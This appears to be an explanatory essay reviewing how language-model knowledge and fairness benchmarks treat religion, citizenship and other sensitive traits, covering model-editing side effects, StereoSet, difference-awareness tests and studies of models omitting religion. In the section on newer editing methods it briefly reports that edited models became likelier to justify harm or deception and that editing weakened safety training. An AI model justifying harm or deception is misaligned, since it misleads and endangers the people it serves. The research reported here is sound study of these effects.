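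Halevy and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate the full set of texts. Its ratings for MEMIT showed a similar rise in xenophobia (+0.192), but falls in injected religion (−0.040) and classism (−0.060). These averages cover edits to every property, and GPT-3.5 was given simpler instructions, which included flagging any mention of religion. The two sets of ratings therefore don't directly contradict each other. Both show a rise in xenophobia, but the rise in injected religion depends on three people's ratings of 91 pairs.

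None of the edits changed anyone's religion, so they can't show what would happen if someone edited a model to say that Constantine the Great was a Muslim. Adding religion (P140) to SeeSaw-CF would be a straightforward way to find out.

### Newer models and methods

No one appears to have repeated these citizenship edits on models from 2025 or 2026, but researchers still use the editing methods. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) compared nine of them, including MEMIT, on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100.

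Newer models may cope better with editing. Li et al. (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, found that larger models and instruction-trained models lost less general knowledge after editing. The SeeSaw-CF results only partly support this. Averaged over eight pairs of properties, Llama 2 lost 17 points of accuracy and its chat version lost 1, but Mistral lost 17 and its instruction-trained version lost 16. Li et al. also found that editing significantly weakened the safety of models, even safety-trained ones.

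AlphaEdit, one of the newer methods, tries to prevent side effects by allowing only changes that leave a sample of stored knowledge untouched. In the notation above, it requires Δ × k′ = 0 for that sample. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) made up to 10,000 edits in a row and tested general abilities along the way. Llama 3 8B's F1 score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, started above 0.8, fell sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. GPT-J, the second-oldest design in the study, held up best. Few people would make 10,000 edits for ordinary corrections, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models and methods are safer.

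The closest recent parallel to the free descriptions is *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), which compared a model before and after edits with ROME, a predecessor of MEMIT that changes a single layer. A conventional test, based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no difference. But in free text, the edited model often wrote about politics or human rights in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union instead of answering the prompt. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the content of the edits probably leaked into unrelated answers. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

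These edits support Halevy and colleagues' method, since a test that used only short answers would have missed the change in both cases. They don't replicate the result, because they weren't about anyone's citizenship.

Editing can also go wrong when it is meant to reduce bias. *LFTF* (2025) used ROME, MEND, MEMIT and a variant of ROME on Llama 3.2 3B to weaken gender stereotypes. Before editing, the probability that "The nurse smiled because" would continue with "she" was 53%, and with "he" 2%. After editing, the probabilities were 0% and 100%, which a test that counted only stereotyped answers would score as a complete success.

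### Invented answers about obscure people

Editing studies test how a model handles facts that someone has changed. A separate danger is that a model will make up a sensitive fact about a person it has no information about. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2023) included a test for this among nine new benchmarks.

Their "bias" benchmark has 732 triples from T-REx, the collection behind LAMA, and covers four relations: gender, sexual orientation, religion and continent. The researchers kept only subjects with at most two links in T-REx, because they wanted to see how much models would invent about subjects that are hardly documented. Builders of factual knowledge benchmarks often remove such subjects.

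The scoring didn't serve that purpose because it measured only accuracy, giving a model a point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. GPT-4 scored 54.10% and GPT-3 34.02%, while BERT and RoBERTa scored zero. The remaining 45.90% of GPT-4's replies could have been inventions, refusals or a mixture.

Like overall accuracy in the earlier example of Models A and B, this score favours a model that guesses over one that answers "I don't know", even if the guesses attribute the wrong religion to more people.

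The procedure also rewarded guessing. The researchers told GPT-3 and GPT-4 to fill the gap with "the most probable words", which discouraged them from answering "unknown". They also worded each question in ten ways and counted the best prediction. If this means one correct answer was enough, a model that chose between "male" and "female" at random each time would fail on only about one person in a thousand.

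In Kronk's figures, most people whose sexual orientation is recorded in Wikidata are not heterosexual. If T-REx has a similar skew, a model could score many points by answering "gay" whenever it is asked about someone's orientation.

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues suggest that the larger models did better because their developers had trained them to be less biased, but more knowledge and better guesses would explain the scores just as well. BERT's score of zero seems more likely to come from a mismatch between its output and the accepted answers than from bias. It got nothing right even when the researchers accepted any of its top five predictions, although gender has two very common answers.

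The idea behind the benchmark remains sound. A test of whether models invent answers should include sensitive relations, because making up someone's sexual orientation can hurt them in ways that making up their record label can't. It should also count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, since a refusal would usually have been the best reply for the obscure people in this benchmark.

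### The same person in six languages

Gekhman and colleagues kept only relations with a single specific answer. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, instead wanted relations with several possible answers, because a model that has to pick one reveals a preference. The seven he chose were religion, country of citizenship, occupation, languages spoken, capital, city of origin and country of origin.

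The dataset includes Boris Spassky, the Soviet chess champion who later became a French citizen. Manev deliberately included such cases, along with some that involve geopolitical disputes, and gave every valid answer its own entry. He checked the answers against Wikidata, with Wikipedia as a fallback.

He then put the questions to four models, Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick, in English, German, Spanish, Swedish, Bulgarian and Korean. The models had to give exactly one answer. Manev asked each question ten times at each of two temperature settings, which control how much a model's answers vary, and counted how often each answer came up.

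To compare two languages, he used the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of counts. If P and Q are the shares of each answer in the two languages and M is their average, then:

distance = √(½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M))

KL(P, M) adds up P × log₂(P / M) over all the answers. The distance is 0 if the shares of each answer are identical in the two languages and 1 if the languages have no answer in common. Suppose a model calls Natalie Portman American eight times and Israeli twice in English, but American three times and Israeli seven times in Korean. The distance is about 0.44, even though every answer is correct.

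Averaged over languages and temperatures, the distances by relation were:

| Relation | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.4051 |
| City of origin | 0.3972 |
| Religion | 0.3634 |
| Capital | 0.1253 |

Manev gives no figure for citizenship, but it must lie between 0.1253 and 0.3634, because religion came third and capital last. Averaged over all relations, the distance between languages was smallest for Spanish and Swedish (0.1258) and largest for Bulgarian and Korean (0.2818).

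The average distance was almost three times as large for religion as for capitals. A benchmark builder who had kept capitals and dropped religion would have concluded that these models are fairly consistent across languages.

Some of that difference is probably an artefact. Manev's method translates each answer into English before comparing languages but doesn't merge broad and narrow answers, so "Catholicism" in Spanish and "Christianity" in Swedish count as different. A separate step for judging correctness accepts "Islam" where the listed answer is "Sunni Islam", but the distances come from the earlier step. Citizenship should be less affected, so it is a pity that its figure is missing.

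Ten answers are also a small sample. If a model is equally likely to call someone American or Israeli in both languages, it could easily produce a 6–4 split in one and a 4–6 split in the other. That alone gives a distance of 0.17, more than the average for capitals. Manev argues that the pattern isn't sampling noise because it appeared at both temperatures, but small samples would inflate the distances at both. Comparing two batches of answers in the same language would show how much of the distance to subtract as noise.

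Manev also tried to make Gemma 3 answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was to tell the model to take the perspective of a typical person who was born, grew up and still lives in Germany, Spain or Bulgaria, and it worked best overall. In one comparison, with only about 25 subjects per language, this method reduced the distance to the Bulgarian answers from 0.583 to 0.490 and to the German answers from 0.524 to 0.396. The drop for Spanish, from 0.466 to 0.411, was not statistically significant.

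He concludes that the differences arise at least partly because the model has several answers available and the language of the question affects which one it gives. For someone with two citizenships, a benchmark in English that accepts either country would mark the model correct every time and miss this effect. One that accepts only the first country listed in Wikidata could make the same model appear to know the answer in one language but not in another.

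## What tests on groups and faith have found

A builder who drops religion from a knowledge benchmark can argue that bias tests, which developers also run, still cover the topic. These tests check whether a model links groups of people to stereotypes. On this view, the knowledge benchmark measures recall on topics with clear answers, while the bias test covers religion, nationality and ethnicity with questions that researchers wrote for the purpose.

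This arrangement has advantages. Bias tests mostly use groups or invented people, so they don't expose the faith of anyone like the little-known chemist in the privacy example. Guesses based on names distort a recall score but are useful evidence in a study of bias. Separate scores also help developers, who may need to fix a stereotype and a gap in knowledge in different ways. But a bias test can make up for the missing questions only if it measures what they would have measured.

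### How StereoSet works

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) set out to measure stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. It is a good test of this argument because its religion terms came from P140, the relation that a cautious builder would remove. Nadeem and colleagues collected the objects of P140 triples and filtered out rare or very specific ones by hand, which left 12 terms. They needed only the faith from each triple, such as "Islam" from (Muhammad Ali, religion, Islam).

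Online workers in the United States then wrote the examples. Each has a context and three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is unrelated. *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues, 2023) reprints a religion example in which the model has to describe how a Muslim man was "in his practice", choosing from "violent", "non-violent" and "orange". In half of the dataset the model fills a gap like this one, and in the other half it chooses a follow-up sentence. Five more workers classified the options, and Nadeem and colleagues kept the 83% of examples on which at least three agreed.

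The scoring compares the probabilities of the options, so a model can't refuse. It produces two percentages. The language score (L) is how often the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, and should be 100. The stereotype score (S) is how often it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, and should be 50. A third figure combines them:

combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

The best language model in the study, a combination of BERT and two versions of GPT-2, had a language score of 93.5 on religion and a stereotype score of 63.8. Its combined score was 93.5 × (100 − 63.8) / 50, or 67.7. A perfect model would get 100 and random choices would get 50.

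Nadeem and colleagues were puzzled that the model's stereotype score for the term "Muslim" was 46.6, a slight preference for the opposite of the stereotype, even though the word "terrorist" appears in 20% of the stereotypes about Muslims. Chance could easily explain this. The full dataset has 1,227 religion examples, but the published part has only 79 in one half and 78 in the other. According to Öztürk and colleagues, each term has between 20 and 33 examples in each half, so the published part can cover only three religion terms, including "Muslim" and "Bible" (which isn't a group of people). "Muslim" would have about 50 examples in all, which puts a score of 46.6 within about two examples of an even split.

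Researchers still build on this design. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls StereoSet a foundational work, and Makovska and colleagues used the same three kinds of sentence in WarBias. But they changed the sentence that opposes the stereotype so that it typically attributes the outcome to a person's individual circumstances, instead of simply denying the stereotype or praising the group.

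### What a stereotype score leaves out

StereoSet can't measure whether a model knows true facts about a group. A model that writes fluent English but has learned nothing about Islam would rank "orange" last and choose "violent" and "non-violent" equally often. Its combined score would be 100, and a model that knew the history of every Muslim country could not score higher.

Accurate knowledge can make a model score as more biased. StereoSet includes the stereotype "I'm going to visit Iraq. Everyone is a Muslim there". Nadeem and colleagues point out that this is false, since about 2% of Iraqis are Christians. But it is close to the truth, so a model with accurate figures can reasonably assign it a higher probability than a sentence that denies it, and StereoSet scores that preference as bias.

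*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on bias triggers in news articles, counts an unqualified claim about a whole group as stereotyping, but not a properly hedged statistic, so "most Iraqis are Muslims" would not count as stereotyping. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) checked StereoSet's examples for six known faults before using them, including true descriptive statements.

BBQ, another widely used bias test, avoids this problem by giving the facts in a short scene, as WarBias does in its question about the two tenants. If the scene doesn't contain the answer, the model should say so. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) used such questions about race combined with gender or social class. Most of the models answered "unknown" so often that few other answers were left for comparing the groups. The "unknown" answers were correct, but they don't show what the models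 know.

### When fairness means telling groups apart

Most bias tests rest on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups alike. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and judged that 32 rely on this assumption. A model could do well on those 32 by ignoring group differences. Wang and colleagues object that some differences are real and matter to the answer. For example, the military draft in the United States applies to men but not women.

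They sort benchmarks into three kinds. Descriptive benchmarks test facts, normative ones test values, and correlation ones test associations without specifying whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. They classify StereoSet as a correlation benchmark, which helps explain the problem with the sentence about Iraq. They found no descriptive benchmark that clearly required a model to recognise differences between groups.

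To fill the gap, they wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions, four on facts and four on values. In half of each set, the groups differ in a way that matters, and in the other half they don't. One factual set is about religion and uses population figures from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. The table shows a question of each type.

| Question | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
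| Which country had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010? | Togo, Sierra Leone, roughly equal | Togo |
| Which country had a higher percentage of Muslims in 2010? | Togo, Gabon, roughly equal | Roughly equal |

Countries count as "roughly equal" when they are within five percentage points of each other. Otherwise, they differ by 5 to 75 points. These questions would suit a knowledge benchmark because they have checkable answers and reveal nothing about any individual.

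Religion also comes up in the factual sets on law and asylum. One legal question asks which item a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American employers must make reasonable allowances for religious practice. An asylum question asks whether Catholics or Protestants could more reasonably claim persecution in Mexico in 2014, and the expected answer is Protestants. Wang and colleagues took the asylum answers from a dataset on discrimination against religious minorities. A group qualifies if its government practises at least two of 36 listed forms of discrimination at the most severe level. This is a rough substitute for asylum law, which looks at each applicant's own case.

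They score each set with two measures. On the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, let A be the number of right answers. On the 1,000 where they don't, let W be the number of times the model wrongly picks one group:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

Difference awareness is the share of real differences that the model recognises. Contextual awareness falls when the model finds differences where there are none. If a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions with a real difference and wrongly picks a group in 200 questions without one, it scores 0.60 on difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, on contextual awareness. Random answers give one third on both. A model that always answers "equal" gets half of all the questions right, but its difference awareness is zero.

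### Models that pass ordinary fairness tests

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B were the fairest on two existing benchmarks, BBQ and DiscrimEval, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. The same two models rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures of difference awareness and contextual awareness. Models with higher scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, tended to have better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

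Developers sometimes try to reduce bias by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as one not to rely on stereotypes. Wang and colleagues tried four such instructions on three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, except on asylum. The drop was largest on questions about values, but it also occurred on questions of fact. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to saying that neither sex was. A developer who checked only an ordinary bias score would miss this damage.

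Wang and colleagues tried the opposite instruction, telling models that fair treatment doesn't always mean equal treatment. Difference awareness rose on the value questions, but contextual awareness generally fell, as the models became more likely to distinguish between groups whether or not there was a reason to.

Readers may reject some of the values behind half of these questions. One set assumes that mistaking a Muslim for a terrorist does more harm than mistaking an atheist for one, and another assumes that affirmative action is justified. The questions on religious populations avoid such disputes, but a model may answer one incorrectly either because it avoids naming differences or because it lacks the facts, such as the number of Christians in Togo.

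*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out all four factual sets for this reason. Questions about religion can therefore be missing from both kinds of test. Builders of knowledge benchmarks may drop them as too sensitive, while fairness researchers drop them because the answers depend too much on knowledge. This is the most serious weakness in the proposed division of labour.

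To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the same questions but first ask the model for the percentage of Christians in each country, then ask which is higher. If the model gives accurate percentages and then calls Togo and Sierra Leone equal, it doesn't lack the knowledge. The researcher could also repeat the comparison with an instruction to be unbiased, to see whether the instruction changes a factual answer.

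Zhang and colleagues used a similar two-step method on the value questions. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether group membership mattered and then answer. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The result fits their explanation, but difference awareness can also rise when a model starts treating groups differently whether or not the differences matter, so the scores need to be checked against contextual awareness.

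The scores also depend on how researchers lay out the questions. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran BBQ and the difference-awareness questions on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 22 formats, which varied, for example, in whether the options were lettered, numbered or bulleted and whether the answer came before or after the reasons. For a typical model and topic, the format explained about 90% of the variation in difference awareness. The only other source of variation in this calculation was chance differences between repeated runs, so the figure doesn't mean that the format matters more than the choice of model.

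Still, changing the format changed how the models ranked on several topics. On BBQ's religion questions, when the scene contained the answer, GLM 4.7 Flash had a bias score of −0.109 in one format and −0.005 in another, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is fair. A tester using only one of these formats could have reported either a modest bias or almost none. Knowledge benchmarks have the same weakness, since BERT's scores on questions about capitals depended on the wording. Builders of both kinds of test should therefore average over several formats.

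### Answers that leave religion out

A model may know a lot about religion and still hardly ever bring it up. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, published in May 2026 by researchers at a foundation and four American universities with religious ties, tried to measure this. The researchers collected 343 everyday questions that don't mention religion, on matters such as grief, marriage, forgiveness and honesty. One is "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" They took 205 from real conversations with ChatGPT and the rest from religious materials, a Jewish non-profit organisation and university researchers.

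A panel of 1,125 people in the United States each rated ten questions on whether they would expect the answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was around 3, or "maybe". Then 27 models answered 150 of the questions, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the answers for any reference to religion. On average, only 8.4% of the answers contained one.

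That low rate was to be expected, because the researchers chose the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between the ratings and the models' behaviour. It is therefore not an estimate for everyday questions in general. An earlier step also favoured their conclusion, because they told language models to keep only those questions from the ChatGPT conversations where a strong answer "would likely be incomplete if it ignored religion".

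Even a passing mention of religion earned full marks, such as including "priest" in a list of people to talk to. This makes the models' failure to mention religion more striking, but it also means that a developer could get a perfect score by adding the same word to every reply. Gemini may not have applied the rule consistently, either. One sample answer, about coping with past mistakes, suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", yet the paper presents it as having no religious content.

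The ratings also depend on who gives them, since more religious people on the American panel expected more references to religion. People in a less religious country would probably have expected fewer. The raters considered a conversation between "two ordinary people", and they may expect, or want, something different from a chatbot. A rating of "maybe" also doesn't translate into a share of answers that should mention religion, and the researchers acknowledge that the two scales aren't directly comparable.

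The researchers also checked whether models mentioned religion more often on questions where people expected it more. Across all 343 questions, the correlation was only 0.257 out of a possible 1. This is better evidence of a mismatch than the 8.4% figure because it doesn't depend on the selection of the 150 questions. But the average ratings differed little between topics, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

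A harder problem is whether public expectation is the right standard. For the question "How old is the universe?", raters tended to expect some religion in the answer, and the paper lists a reply of about 13.8 billion years as an example of an omission, though that reply fully answers the question. Expectations also tend to follow the majority. In a country with one dominant faith, most people might expect advice to draw on that faith, and a model that met that expectation would serve members of other faiths badly.

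It seems better to judge a response by how useful it is to the person asking. A test could check whether a model offers religious support after a user mentions a faith, or whether it asks if the user would welcome a religious perspective. The researchers recommend the second as one possible improvement and leave tests with religious and non-religious users to future work.

*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026) tested 46 models for an evangelical organisation and found that scores on ethics changed significantly when the question included the words "according to Christianity". This suggests that models that leave religion out of an answer can still draw on a religious view when asked for one.

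The omission study is also inconsistent about where religion is missing. According to its summary and discussion, models mention religion more readily on abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than on practical ones, such as grief. But according to one passage in the results, models scored higher on grief and lower on meaning and purpose. The study does support the claim that current models seldom mention religion unprompted on these 150 questions. It doesn't show hostility to religion, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

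### Withholding a trait from a decision system

The work on difference awareness and on omission supports the modest conclusion that silence about a trait is not the same as fair treatment. A model that calls Togo and Sierra Leone equal gives an inoffensive but wrong answer. Advice on grief that never mentions religion may suit some readers but not others. But silence isn't always unfair. For example, a bank should not consider an applicant's religion when deciding on a loan.

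Hiding a trait such as religion doesn't guarantee that it plays no part in a decision. Researchers who study automated decisions call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and have known about its weakness for years. For example, a bank might delete religion from its loan applications and train a system on past decisions in which its staff often turned Muslims down. The system still receives names and postcodes. If these correlate with religion in the bank's data, the system can learn to reject many of the same people without being given their religion.

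Withholding a trait can also make existing unfairness harder to correct. Wang and colleagues cite medical research by Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, which found that algorithms that ignore race can correct for racial disparities less well than algorithms that use it.

The comparison with benchmarks is limited because the bank at least removes one direct way religion could affect a decision, while dropping religion from a benchmark does not change the model.

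The bank and a developer checking a model are more alike when they look for bias, because both need data on religion to detect it. That is why the AI Act makes an exception for this use of the data.
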